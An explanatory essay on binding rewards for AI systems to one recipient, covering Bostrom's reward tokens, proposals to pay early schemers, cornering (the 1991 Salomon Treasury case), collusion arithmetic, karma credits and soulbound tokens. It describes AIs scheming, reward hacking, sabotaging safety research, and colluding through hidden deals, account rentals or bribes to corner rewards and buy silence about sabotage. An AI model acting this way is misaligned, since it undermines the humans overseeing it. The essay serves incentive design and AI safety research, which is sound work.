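# Non-transferable rewards for AI systems: binding a reward to one recipient to prevent trading and cornering

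## Why a reward might be bound to one AI

A non-transferable reward is a payment that only its intended recipient can benefit from. An airline ticket is an example, because the name on it has to match the traveler's passport. In AI safety, the idea is relevant to proposals to pay AI systems for cooperating with humans. Such payment keeps an AI cooperative only while humans remain the source of it. If AIs can sell their rewards to one another, one of them may end up holding most of the supply, and the others will then have more reason to please that AI than to please the people who issue the rewards.

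The recipient is the entity that humans give a reward to and intend as its only beneficiary. Binding is any rule, device or property that ties the reward to that recipient. An airline ticket, for example, is bound to a passenger by a rule and by staff who check passports at the gate. Software has no passport to check, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

In the basic incentive scheme, humans hold something that an AI wants and cannot make for itself. "Wants" here means only that the AI's behaviour reliably favours outcomes in which it gets the thing. Humans hand over the reward in instalments while the AI behaves well, and stop when it does not. The AI has reason to cooperate if it can expect more from its best option within the rules than from its best option outside them.

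That second quantity can be enormous. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has an even chance of seizing everything. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it might well not believe them. Rewards look more promising for an AI that is unlikely to succeed in a rebellion, or one whose wants take few resources to satisfy.

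### Bostrom's reward tokens

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early scheme of this kind in the discussion of incentive methods in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), crediting the idea to Carl Shulman. Before building the AI, its developers generate a set of ciphers and the secret numbers, or keys, that unlock them. They write the ciphers into the AI's motivation system so that obtaining the keys is a goal in itself, not a way to get something else. Bostrom calls these keys "cryptographic reward tokens". The developers lock the keys away, release them at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them.

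The AI cannot make a key for itself unless it breaks the cipher. An AI that only wanted to feel rewarded could rewire itself to feel that way, which AI researchers call wireheading, but an AI that wants the keys themselves gains nothing from falsely believing it has them. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives protection against wireheading as the purpose of the cryptography. Bostrom did not think the protection was perfect. Random numbers may leave traces in the device that produced them, a very capable system might guess the seed of a pseudorandom generator, and a superintelligence might build computers that break the cipher.

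Bostrom also fixed how much each token is worth. The first brings the AI 99% of the most utility it could ever have, the second brings 99% of what remains, and so on, so that after n tokens it has reached 1 − 0.01ⁿ of its maximum. The next token is therefore always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones together. Suppose a plot to secure the later tokens raises the risk of losing the next one from 1% to 2%. That added risk reduces the AI's expected gain by about 0.99% of everything it still stands to gain. All the later tokens together make up only 1% of that total, and a cooperative AI would collect most of it anyway, so the AI should expect to lose more from the plot than it gains. The calculation assumes that the AI trusts its operator to deliver the tokens. Bostrom noted that it might not, because the operator could change its mind, raise the standard, or become unable to deliver.

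Bostrom considered one AI and one operator, and left open what happens when there are several AIs. The outcome then depends largely on whether the AIs have the same ciphers. If two AIs do, as exact duplicates would, a key that humans release to the first also works as a reward for the second. A key is only a number, so the first AI can send the second a copy and keep its own, and one release can reward both. If each AI has its own ciphers, one AI's key does not reward another, although an AI that obtained another's next key could withhold it and demand something in return.

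A third possibility is a token that every AI values and nobody can duplicate. The steep schedule would then encourage trade, because a third token is worth almost nothing to an AI that already has two, which could sell it to an AI that has none and values a first token at nearly everything.

### Proposals to pay AI systems for cooperation

From 2025 the discussion turned to systems that AI companies might run within a few years. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, discusses such systems in detail. It was published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be working against their developers. A schemer is an AI that hides its opposition to its developers. The paper considers early schemers, which have no more than about a 1% chance of winning significant control of the future and should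 expect a more capable successor to replace them. They could still demonstrate their own misalignment, report security holes, or stop sabotaging safety research.

In return, the company would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. Trustees would hold the donation, keeping most of it in escrow until society is stable and there are better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The AI could then direct the money to anything harmless, such as a charitable cause, computing time to reflect on its own values, or running copies of itself. Redwood Research concedes that an AI that strongly prefers having resources now rather than later would find this unattractive.

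An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue the company if the money never comes. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) gets around this with human intermediaries, an idea that grew out of a discussion with Gabriel Weil. The company signs a separate contract with each of several people whom the AIs trust. Each of them publicly recommends that the AIs work for the company, and the company owes each of them a compensation package if the AIs turn out to have complied and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AIs to spend the package, or any court settlement in its place, as they ask. Courts would enforce the contract but not this promise, and a commenter on Nardo's post pointed out that the intermediaries would be tempted to keep the money. The commenter suggested using an escrow agent, or binding the payment with a program on a shared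 ledger that can send it only to one fixed account or back to the company.

Writers for LawAI, a legal research institute, propose removing the intermediary by giving AI systems basic private-law rights, especially contract rights, so that the AI itself is the party to the deal.

Lukas Finnveden has worked on a different obstacle, which is that companies routinely lie to AI systems in tests, so an AI has little reason to believe an offer. He proposed that companies publish rules on when they will be honest with their models, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is a sample of such rules. A company adopting it would say that it intends, but does not firmly commit, to compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping. To make later payment possible, it would keep the weights of every deployed model, along with the prompts and context from experiments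 in which it deceived a model. It would also admit that nobody yet knows what counts as the relevant individual. Finnveden has also argued against paying AIs for their labour as such, because he expects most of the benefit to come from AIs disclosing a few things, above all whether they are misaligned.

Most of these proposals offer money or a claim on future resources, and money is easy to transfer. That hardly matters for a charitable donation, but it matters more for the strategic argument behind the deals. Redwood Research describes humans and a later, stronger AI competing for the early AI's help. Humans have the advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly, whereas the later AI can offer nothing in advance. That advantage is smaller when the AIs exist at the same time, and a transferable reward gives them something to pay each other with.

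In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a commitment device is most likely to work if humans set it up while they still have leverage over the AI. The model also shows that if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, the share left to humans falls to a baseline level or below as soon as any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. This is a theorem about a stylised world, but it gives a reason to care where rewards end up as well as who first earned them, because a transferable reward can reach an AI that humans would never have chosen to reward.

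### Two meanings of "reward"

In machine learning, a reward is the score that a program or a person gives to what a model produces during reinforcement learning. An algorithm uses the score to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model need not value the score or even have any information about it. The rewards in a deal are instead goods that an AI cooperates to get, and they need not change the AI at all.

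Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* focuses on an AI that largely wants to help but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. Such a model values a high score for its own sake. Developers could give it what it wants at little cost, but would withhold the reward when they notice it acting dangerously. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers deliberately cultivate a fairly safe motivation of this sort before reinforcement learning, so that a faulty training signal strengthens it rather than something worse. They would then try to satisfy that motivation once the model is in use.

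Paying in scores has an obvious hazard if it happens during training, since a generous score for bad work teaches bad work. The post *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* avoids this by choosing an object with no part in training, a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The AI's utility would be

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · 1[cube on desk at time t] dt, with λ = ln(2)/3 ≈ 0.231 per year,

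where the bracketed term is 1 while the cube is there and 0 otherwise. The rate λ puts half of the total value in the first three years, roughly the period when the model is in service. No AI can hoard this reward or resell it, because it is a state of the world and not a holding. The price is that humans cannot reward one AI and withhold payment from its neighbour if both care about the same cube.

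A reward that is easy to provide may not satisfy an AI that has other wants. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that adding an easily satisfied want to one that isn't makes a set of wants that nobody can satisfy. If so, an AI with all the reward it can enjoy may still collect more to trade with other AIs for whatever else it wants.

### The holder is software

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training and stored in a file, that determine how it behaves. An instance is one running process of the model, with its own context and memory. A company can run thousands of instances from one set of weights. A copy is an exact duplicate of the weights and any stored state the model has.

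Software usually holds property through an account. A shared ledger is a record of accounts and balances that many computers keep in agreement so that no single party can secretly change it; a blockchain is the best-known kind. To act for an account, a program needs the account's private key, a secret number that lets whoever has it sign instructions. This key identifies a holder, unlike the keys in Bostrom's scheme, which were themselves the reward. The computers that maintain the ledger check whether the signature is valid, but not which program made it.

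### Ten AIs and a hundred hours

Suppose ten AIs each receive 10 hours a month of a service that only humans can supply, and that whoever controls 60 of the 100 total hours can dictate terms to the rest. The numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. In a real market, the threshold would depend on how badly the others need hours beyond their own ration.

Forging means making a fake that passes for a reward from the issuer, as when one of the ten presents a false claim to an extra 10 hours. Inflating means issuing more rewards than the supply can cover. If claims to 200 hours circulate against 100 hours of work, each one-hour claim yields 30 minutes. Bostrom's ciphers address forging directly. They also limit inflating, because the developers fix the set of keys before the AI exists.

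The remaining terms concern genuine rewards. A transfer moves a reward, or the right to it, from one holder to another. Pooling means that several holders use their rewards as one stock, with or without a formal transfer. For example, six of the ten AIs could keep their own hours and agree to spend all 60 on a single plan. Cornering is gaining control of enough of a supply to dictate terms to everyone else who wants it. One AI can do this by buying the full 10-hour rations of five others, which brings its total to 60 hours. The pool of six reaches the same total without a sale.

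A single buyer with 60 hours weakens the humans' hold over it in two ways. If unused hours carry over, it has six months of its normal ration, so a threat to cut it off next month loses much of its force. It can also set conditions for supplying the other nine AIs, such as their silence about its sabotage. But the humans still issue the next 100 hours, and the buyer has to purchase again each month unless the five sellers have also signed away their future rations.

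## What a ban on transfer does to buying, pooling and cornering

A buyer can corner a supply only if they have a large holding and other people need the same thing soon and have no substitute for it. In financial markets, those people are often short sellers, who have promised to deliver something they do not yet own.

### A corner in Treasury notes

On 22 May 1991 the US Treasury auctioned about $12.2 billion of two-year notes, which are loans to the government that investors can resell. Salomon Brothers, a large securities firm, and its customers ended up with nearly all of them. The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) reconstructs the episode, mostly from Salomon's disclosures.

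Before the auction, dealers had sold notes for delivery on 31 May, expecting to get them by then. Pre-auction trading put the interest rate at about 6.83%. Salomon bid at 6.81%, which meant offering a slightly higher price. It bid for $4.2 billion on its own account, $4.287 billion for one customer, $2 billion for another and $130 million for several more. These were the best bids, so the Treasury filled them completely, and many other dealers did not get the notes they had promised to deliver.

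To prevent this kind of concentration, the Treasury barred any single bidder from winning more than 35% of an issue. Salomon's own bid was just under the limit, but it had not reported the $590 million of notes it bought in pre-auction trading. It also bid $500 million more in a customer's name than the customer said it had authorised, and kept those notes. Salomon's own bid and these two amounts total about $5.3 billion, or 43% of the issue. The report gives the final concentration as 94%, but describes this in one passage as Salomon's position alone and in another as the combined share of Salomon and its customers. The individual bids are more consistent with the combined share.

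The dealers who were short had to buy or borrow this particular two-year note, because their contracts specified it. A dealer borrows a note by lending cash to its owner, and the scarcer the note, the less interest the owner has to pay. Salomon generally paid one to two percentage points less than the usual rate. In its *Competitive Impact Statement*, the Justice Department alleged that Salomon and other holders controlled essentially all the notes available for lending in June and part of July, and that they agreed to hold some back. Salomon paid $27.5 million to settle this claim without admitting it, as part of a wider settlement of $290 million.

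Salomon bought most of its position directly from the issuer at auction, which is not a resale. The rest of the scheme needed transfer. Transfer allowed dealers to promise notes they did not own, and it allowed Salomon to take over notes bought in a customer's name, buy more after the auction, and profit by lending them out. Without transfer, nobody would have been short of the notes. The alleged agreement to hold notes back, however, required no transfer, because each holder could keep its own notes and lend out fewer of them.

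Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, examined 14 well-known corners between 1863 and 1980, of which ten succeeded. In the 1864 corner of the Harlem railroad, Cornelius Vanderbilt and his allies owned 137,000 shares when only 110,000 existed, because short sellers had sold them the difference. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often corners succeed in general, but they do show how corners can fail. The four that failed did so because new supply reached the market or the government intervened.

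In 1992 the Treasury kept its notes tradable, but it checked bidders' identities more strictly and promised to issue more of any note that was in acute and lasting shortage. The humans in the example of ten AIs cannot add supply if 100 hours a month is the most they can work, so a ban on transfer is more attractive for them than it was for the Treasury.

### Four ways to get the use of another AI's reward

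Suppose one of the ten AIs has its ration of 10 hours and wants to control 60. The humans have banned transfer, so they provide each hour of service only to the AI it was originally given to.

The buyer's simplest option is to purchase the reward itself, so that the issuer's records show a new holder. The ban stops this if the issuer enforces it.

The buyer could instead purchase the benefit of a reward without taking ownership of it. For example, another AI could book its own 10 hours and ask the human worker to do what the buyer wants, and the records would still show the right recipient. If the reward is an entry on a ledger, the holder can rent out the whole account. Treasury dealers used a similar method. To make it easier for small bidders to take part, the Treasury let them buy up to a fixed amount at the average auction price. Some firms had their employees each bid for the maximum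 and then sell the notes to the firm. The Treasury had banned trading in such notes before the auction since 1983, but a ban that expires only delays the purchase, and these employees sold very shortly after the auction.

Someone could also buy control of the holder. If six AIs take instructions from one operator, that operator can use all 60 of their hours without any transfer. The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve describe guidelines for this problem, which count several bidders as one if they belong to the same corporate group or if someone makes their investment decisions centrally. In February 1991, officials noticed large bids under two names that both included "Warburg", but the Treasury did not decide until April to treat the two firms as one bidder in future. One of the bids turned out to be Salomon's own, placed in a customer's name without permission. An issuer of AI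 rewards would have the same trouble with one party running many accounts under false identities.

Finally, the buyer might persuade or pay the humans who issue the reward to increase its ration or cut off a rival. Any additional hours would then be genuine rewards, which a ban on transfer doesn't cover. In the 1860s Daniel Drew, a director of the Erie railroad, used his position to issue new shares when he needed them to cover his own short sales. Banning transfer may make such influence more valuable, because an AI that wants more than its ration can no longer get it openly from other AIs.

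Humans could try to ban the agreements as well as the transfers. The Justice Department considered asking the court to forbid Salomon from agreeing with other holders to withhold notes. It decided against this, partly because it could not define the forbidden conduct without a long list of exceptions for legitimate business. A ban on agreements between AIs that work together on ordinary tasks would be hard to define for the same reason, since an agreement to spend 60 hours on one plan may be what their employer wants.

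A ban on transfer prevents only outright purchases, but it leaves a buyer dependent on other AIs. An AI that owns 60 hours can use them without anyone's help, while one that has bought promises from five others needs each of them to keep its promise every month, and any of them could report the arrangement.

### When a hidden deal is worth making

Suppose a month's ration is worth 10 to its holder and 18 to a buyer. If they can trade openly, any price between 10 and 18 leaves both better off. Under a ban they need a hidden channel, which loses some of that value because the holder may explain the buyer's problem badly to the human worker, or the worker may become suspicious and refuse.

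Let k be the fraction of the buyer's value that gets through. The buyer will then pay at most 18k, so a deal exists when

18k > 10, or k > 10/18 ≈ 0.56.

At k = 0.8, the benefit is worth 14.4 to the buyer and 10 to the holder, so the two AIs can share a gain of 4.4 by trading. At k = 0.5, it is worth only 9 to the buyer, so no price would be acceptable to both.

The reasoning comes from the economics of collusion. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker, but the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole later studied firms that secretly pay off their regulators. In their model, a firm has to spend 1 + λ to give an official something worth 1. This is equivalent to k = 1/(1 + λ), so the deal in the example fails once λ goes above 0.8.

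In their model the payment loses value on its way to the official, whereas in the example the benefit loses value on its way to the buyer. If both happen, the fractions that survive multiply. When 80% survives in each direction, 64% of the value remains and the deal goes ahead, but at 70% in each direction only 49% remains and the deal fails.

Binding is therefore a matter of degree. A rule that lowers k from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the deal less profitable but doesn't stop it, while lowering it to 0.5 stops the deal. The same rule can stop one pair of AIs from trading but not another. For example, a buyer who values the ration at 40 needs a k of only 0.25.

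An AI that is trying to corner the supply may be a buyer of this sort. Suppose it already controls 50 hours, and the last ration of 10 would also let it dictate terms to the others. If the hours are worth 18 to it and that power is worth another 100, the ration is worth 118, and a channel that loses nine-tenths of the value would still be worth using. The holder of the last ration could demand a very high price if it knew this, but both sides would still gain from a deal. A binding strong enough to stop everyday trades may therefore fail to stop cornering, which is the case that matters most.

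How much the holder gives up also matters. If the reward is an answer to a question, the holder can use it and then pass it on. If the holder loses only 2 by passing it on, instead of 10, the deal works whenever k is above about 0.11.

Humans can make hidden deals less attractive by punishing them. If they detect a deal with probability p and then withhold rewards worth F from the two AIs, the condition becomes 18k > 10 + pF. At k = 0.8 and a 5% chance of detection, F would have to be at least 88 to deter the deal, or nearly nine months of rations at the holder's valuation.

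Tirole's model suggests paying the holder to report the offer. A holder that reports the offer keeps its ration, worth 10, so at k = 0.8 any bounty above 4.4 leaves it better off than the most the buyer could pay. The more value the channel loses, the smaller the bounty has to be. Two AIs could stage an offer to collect the bounty, unless the issuer deducts it from the rewards of the AI that made the offer.

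### When an AI would want more than its own share

These deals need a buyer who values the ration more than its holder does. If the AIs are alike and have equal rations, there may be no such buyer. Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each additional unit matters less to them than the one before. The form it prefers is called constant absolute risk aversion, and gives an AI with wealth w a utility of

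u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α determines how quickly the returns diminish. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1.

If we apply the formula to hours, with α set at 0.1 per hour, the first 10 hours are worth 0.63 and the next 10 only 0.23. An AI that buys a second ration therefore gains less than another AI loses by selling its only one. If a given payment matters equally to both, no payment would leave both better off, even at k = 1. Trade between such AIs would tend to even out their holdings, as with Bostrom's tokens.

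In Forethought's example, α is 0.01 per dollar. The AI believes it has a 50% chance of seizing almost unlimited resources, and a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because $394 gives it 98% of its maximum utility. This also limits the appeal of cornering, since once the AI has $394, controlling every other AI's rewards could add at most the remaining 2%.

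Humans could dissuade a less risk-averse AI from a takeover and still find that it had cornered a small market. With α at 0.000001, the AI in Forethought's example still cooperates for an offer of about $3.94 million. But it is nearly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so its returns hardly diminish over small amounts. If a month's hours are worth a few hundred dollars, it would keep buying them at a profit for a long time.

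Forethought warns that an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394 by cooperating. An AI with α at 0.1 per dollar would make that choice. It would also be cheap to bribe, because it would prefer a small, certain payment from another AI to a large, uncertain one from humans.

An AI with diminishing returns on wealth may still have a use for hours in bulk. If a project needs 60 hours and is worthless at 50, the last ration is worth more than the first. AIs may also care about who else benefits. Forethought considers instances that value a payment to another instance of the same weights as much as a payment to themselves, and instances that place no value on it. To be safe in both cases, it recommends paying every instance, which costs about 10 cents a day each in the $394 example. Instances that fully share each other's interests would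 pool their rewards without payment whenever one had a better use for the hours than another.

Forethought presents risk aversion as a target for training, and expects real AIs to approximate the formula loosely at best. As an early step, it suggests measuring how risk-averse companies' current models are. Developers have little basis for assuming that a particular model would be content with its own share until someone has measured its risk aversion.

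### What the ban costs

A ban on transfer also prevents harmless trades. In the example, it forgoes a gain of 8 a month, the difference between the ration's value to the buyer and its value to the holder. The ban also gives the AI less reason to cooperate, because an AI that values its hours at 10 could otherwise have sold them for as much as 18. Humans may therefore have to offer it more.

The loss from a ban on transfer depends on who would have bought the rewards. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (Weitzman, 1977) compares selling a scarce good with handing it out in equal shares. Selling works better when people's needs differ a lot and their incomes do not, but equal shares work better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal, because what people will pay then depends more on wealth than on need. For the same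 reason, the loss from a ban is probably smaller when one AI is much richer than the others, which is also when cornering is most likely.

Che, Gale and Kim (2013) found in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* that when some people are short of money, giving out a good by lottery and letting the winners sell it can produce more total value than an ordinary market. Poor winners who value the good highly can keep it, while winners who do not care for it can sell it to someone who does. A ban on resale would prevent those sales.

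Using data on original sales and resales for major rock concerts, Leslie and Sorensen (2014) estimate in *Resale and Rent-Seeking* that resale increased the value people got from tickets by 5% on average. About a third of this gain was wasted, partly through fans' and brokers' efforts to get underpriced tickets first and partly through the costs of reselling them. Their earlier paper, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, put the waste at half. A ban on resale would thus have reduced the tickets' value by roughly 3%. AIs with very different uses for human work could lose far more from a ban on transfer.

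A seller can also remove the profit from resale by charging the full market price. *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Bhave and Budish, 2017) found that Ticketmaster's auctions eliminated, on average, the profit from reselling underpriced tickets. Auctions do not suit a reward for good behaviour, because they give the hours to the AI that pays most, however it has behaved.

### Agents that pay each other

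A ban may also prevent AIs from cooperating in useful ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, tested this with simulated agents in a room. An agent earned 10 points for leaving by the door, but the door opened only if another agent pulled a lever, and that agent lost 1 point for moving to the lever. Agents that learned only from their own scores failed to get out, since pulling the lever earned them nothing. When each agent could also learn how much reward to give the others, the agents learned to reward whoever pulled the lever, and the group came close to the best possible total score.

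Other experiments have had similar results. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lupu and Precup let agents harvesting a shared resource give reward to one another, and found that this could greatly improve their learning. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues used games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting together but each takes a risk by relying on the other. Agents that could make gifts settled on hunting together more often.

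All of these were small games, and the gifts were training scores, not goods that an agent had bargained for. Still, an AI could use the ability to pay another agent for bad purposes as well as good ones, such as paying it to keep quiet about a security hole rather than to pull a lever.

### Credits that cannot be traded

A ban on transfer loses some value because a recipient's need for the reward changes over time. An AI may need human help urgently one month and hardly at all the next. Economists and engineers have designed a non-tradable credit, called karma, that lets users shift their share over time without selling it.

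*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) explains karma with the example of priority lanes on a highway. Every driver has karma tokens and bids some of them each day for access to the fast lanes. The highest bidders get in and give up tokens, which the system shares out among the users at the end of the day, so drivers who gave way have more to bid with later. A driver who exaggerates the urgency of a trip today has fewer tokens left for a trip that really is urgent.

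The same could work for human hours. Suppose AI A values an additional ration at 18 this month while AI B values its own at 10, and next month the values are reversed. A outbids B this month, and B outbids A the next. Over the two months, each has given up a ration worth 10 and gained one worth 18. Neither has sold anything to the other, because every payment goes through the issuer.

Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, karma bidding leads to the outcome with the highest long-run Nash welfare. This is the product of everyone's long-run benefits, so an outcome that leaves one user with almost nothing scores badly. The result depends on repeated allocation, because in a one-time allocation users have no later round to save for, and each does best by claiming the greatest possible urgency.

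There is still little practical evidence. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) names only one real-life system of this type, which allocates donated food to food banks in the United States. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited people online and repeatedly paired them at random to bid for a resource as their urgency changed. Almost everyone did at least as well under karma as under random allocation. People whose bids were on average within one unit of the theoretical optimum gained the most, and those who were off by as much as three or four units still gained something.

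For AI rewards, karma would make hidden deals less tempting, because an AI with an urgent need would have a permitted way to meet it. Karma would not help an AI that always values the hours more than others do. An AI could also save its credits and win several months in a row, so the issuer would probably need to limit how many credits an AI can save. AIs could also still pay each other to bid low. The experiment is weak evidence about that risk, because people who meet a new partner at random have little chance to build a lasting arrangement.

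## Soulbound tokens and the renting of the accounts that hold them

One way to enforce a ban on transferring a reward is to record the reward as a soulbound token, an entry on a shared ledger. The program that keeps the entry rejects every instruction to move it from the account that received it. The designers of soulbound tokens intended them for university degrees and club memberships, but the same code could record that an AI is entitled to 10 hours of human work a month.

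### From game items to ledger entries

The term "soulbound" comes from *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which players collect weapons and armour. A player who picks up a soulbound item can't sell it or give it away. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *Account-bound tokens* gives the example of a sword called Thunderfury, which took a raid by forty players to make. The player who picked it up could not even pass it to another of their own characters, so anyone who saw the sword could be sure that its owner had been through the raid.

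Players still found ways around the rule. In *Soulbound* (2022), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, points out that a player can hire professionals to kill the dragon and leave the player the loot, or buy somebody else's whole character with real money. Buying the character is like buying control of an AI that holds a reward. Buterin nevertheless thought the rule made the game much better than one in which every item has a price.

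Buterin proposed bringing the rule to Ethereum, where programs called smart contracts keep records of tokens. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a token that is not interchangeable with others, like a ticket for a particular seat. People can normally sell NFTs, so holding one shows only that someone earned it or bought it from someone who did, which makes a sellable NFT useless as a driving licence. He was also worried about tokens that carry votes, because if people can sell them, a rich buyer who wants control can buy out everyone else.

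POAP is a service that gives people a token for attending an event. Adidas used it to give fans a free token that could bring priority access to a merchandise sale, and many of the tokens were quickly sold to the highest bidder. POAP had chosen not to block transfers because users sometimes need to move everything to a new account for security, and because a user can get around a simple block by creating an account just to hold the token and then selling that account. The POAP team suggested that anyone relying on a token should check whether its current holder is the original one.

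In *Decentralized Society* (May 2022), Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin expanded the idea into a much larger plan. They call an account a Soul, and imagine employers, universities and clubs issuing tokens to it until it holds something like an extended CV. A lender could use these tokens to judge a borrower who has no collateral, and the borrower could not hide an unpaid loan by moving the token that records it to another account. The plan allows a person to have more than one Soul and does not assume that Souls cannot be sold. Weyl and colleagues expected other parts of the design, mainly the method for recovering lost accounts, to make such sales unattractive.

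### From issue to recovery

Suppose humans give each of the ten AIs a soulbound token worth 10 hours of human work a month. They use a smart contract to create a token in each AI's account. An AI claims its hours by signing a request with the account's private key, and the human worker checks that the signature is valid and that the account holds a token. If the AI tries to send the token to another account, the contract rejects the transfer even though the signature is valid.

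The issuer may also be able to revoke the token by destroying it, which Ethereum developers call burning. This lets humans stop rewarding an AI that has broken the terms.

An AI that loses its private key can no longer sign for its account, and it can't move the token to a new one. The Defiant, a blockchain finance news site, listed lost keys first among the problems raised when the paper came out. The simplest solution is for the issuer to burn the token and create a replacement in a new account. Weyl and colleagues think this suits employers, churches and clubs, which know their members and can check by phone or in person who is asking. The organisers of a single concert don't know their audience in this way.

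"Decentralized Society: Finding Web3's Soul" also proposes community recovery, in which the holder gets the account back if members of enough of the account's communities agree. They would confirm the holder's identity through a conversation, a meeting or a shared secret. This check would be less reliable for an AI, since an exact copy has the same memories and knows the same secrets.

Recovery is also supposed to discourage sales. Someone who sells an account can later tell their communities that they have lost the key, and take the account back. A buyer who foresees this won't pay much. Buterin describes a working example in Proof of Humanity, a registry of people who have each recorded a video of themselves. The original owner of a profile can make a new video asking for its removal, and Kleros, an online arbitration service, decides whether both videos show the same person. The owner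 can then register again, and anyone who bought the old profile loses it.

A seller's ability to reclaim its account protects against long sales better than short ones. Suppose a buyer values an AI's monthly ration at 18 and would pay up to 216 for a year of it. If the seller can reclaim the account after a month, the buyer may pay for twelve months and receive one. But the buyer can avoid this by paying monthly or after each hour of work. It can still use 60 hours every month, because by the time a seller reclaims an account, the buyer has already used the hours it paid for.

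### Who may destroy or replace a token

Ethereum developers have written several standards for soulbound tokens so that wallets and marketplaces can recognise the tokens. Each standard is named ERC followed by a number. Three of them block transfers in much the same way but differ on who can destroy or replace a token.

The simplest standard for soulbound tokens is *ERC-5192* (Daubenschütz and Anders, 2022). It requires a token's contract to report whether the token is locked and to block every transfer while it is. The standard includes a signal for unlocking, so an issuer can write a contract that later releases the token for sale. It has no rules on destroying or reissuing tokens, so whoever writes the contract decides how to handle both. In *FINAL EIP-5192*, a forum thread about the standard, one participant welcomed that it neither requires nor forbids permanent locking, because this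 would answer critics who worried about lost keys.

ERC-4973, a standard modeled on Thunderfury, gives the holder more control. The holder must sign before receiving a token and can remove it at any time. The standard leaves each developer to decide how to handle revocation by the issuer and replacement after a lost key. It also suggests guarding against lost keys by issuing the token to an account that several keys can control, but this makes the token easier to share.

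The third standard, *ERC-5484* (Cai, 2022), requires the issuer to state, before the recipient signs for a token, who may burn it. Nobody can change this later. The choices are the issuer, the holder, both or neither. Cai suggests the issuer for a loan record, the holder for a paid membership, both for credentials, and neither for a credit history. To move a token to a new account, whoever may burn it does so, and the issuer creates a replica at the new address.

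Who can burn a token affects whether an AI can trust the reward it is offered. If only the issuer can burn it, humans can punish an AI that rents out its account, but they can also take back a reward the AI has already earned. If nobody can burn it, the AI can rely on the reward, but humans can't revoke the token or move it if the key is lost. Issuing a new token each month would reduce this tradeoff. Humans could make each token impossible to burn and still stop issuing new ones at the end of the month, and if a key were lost, the AI would lose at most one ration.

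### Tokens for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as trading or placing orders. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes giving each agent an AgentBound Token, which would serve as a tamper-proof birth certificate and record how the agent has behaved since.

An agent would have to stake its token (put it up as collateral) before doing anything risky. In Chaffer's example, a trading AI stakes a token certifying that it complies with market rules to receive live stock exchange data. If it manipulates the market, it automatically loses part of its stake, and repeat offences lead to a temporary ban. Organisations of humans and well-performing AIs would check agents' conduct, and a panel of humans could review disputed penalties.

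Chaffer also wants to prevent a few rich agents from dominating decisions about the system. An agent's influence would depend on its usefulness as well as its stake, and would fade if it stopped contributing. The system would limit how much any one agent could stake for voting, and large holders might lose exponentially more than small ones for misconduct. These rules work only if the system can tell which accounts belong to the same party. Otherwise a large holder could spread its stake over many small accounts, avoiding both the limit and the heavier penalties.

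The proposal also allows the kind of rental that binding is meant to prevent. A logistics AI could lease its safety certificate to a fleet of delivery vehicles for a fee, while remaining liable if the fleet broke the rules. Liability makes the AI more careful about its customers, but leasing can still be profitable. Suppose the AI charges 9 and has a 5% chance of losing a certificate worth 120 because of the fleet's misconduct. Its expected loss is 6, leaving an expected profit of 3. This may be acceptable for a safety certificate, because someone remains responsible for the vehicles, but it would be a poor rule for a reward that only one AI should enjoy.

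Chaffer calls the proposal a research agenda and "purely theoretical", and says others still need to study its feasibility. Chaffer presents no deployed system or experiment, so there is no evidence yet that staking and decay would change how agents behave.

### Agent identities that people can sell

ERC-8004 is a standard that helps agents find and assess one another. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries, which cover agents' identities, their reputations, and the validation of their work. Unlike an AgentBound Token, an ERC-8004 identity is an ordinary NFT, so its owner can sell it.

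If humans issued rewards to whoever holds a particular ERC-8004 identity, each reward would be as easy to sell as the identity, even if the reward were soulbound. Someone who bought the identity might also acquire a reputation that another agent had earned.

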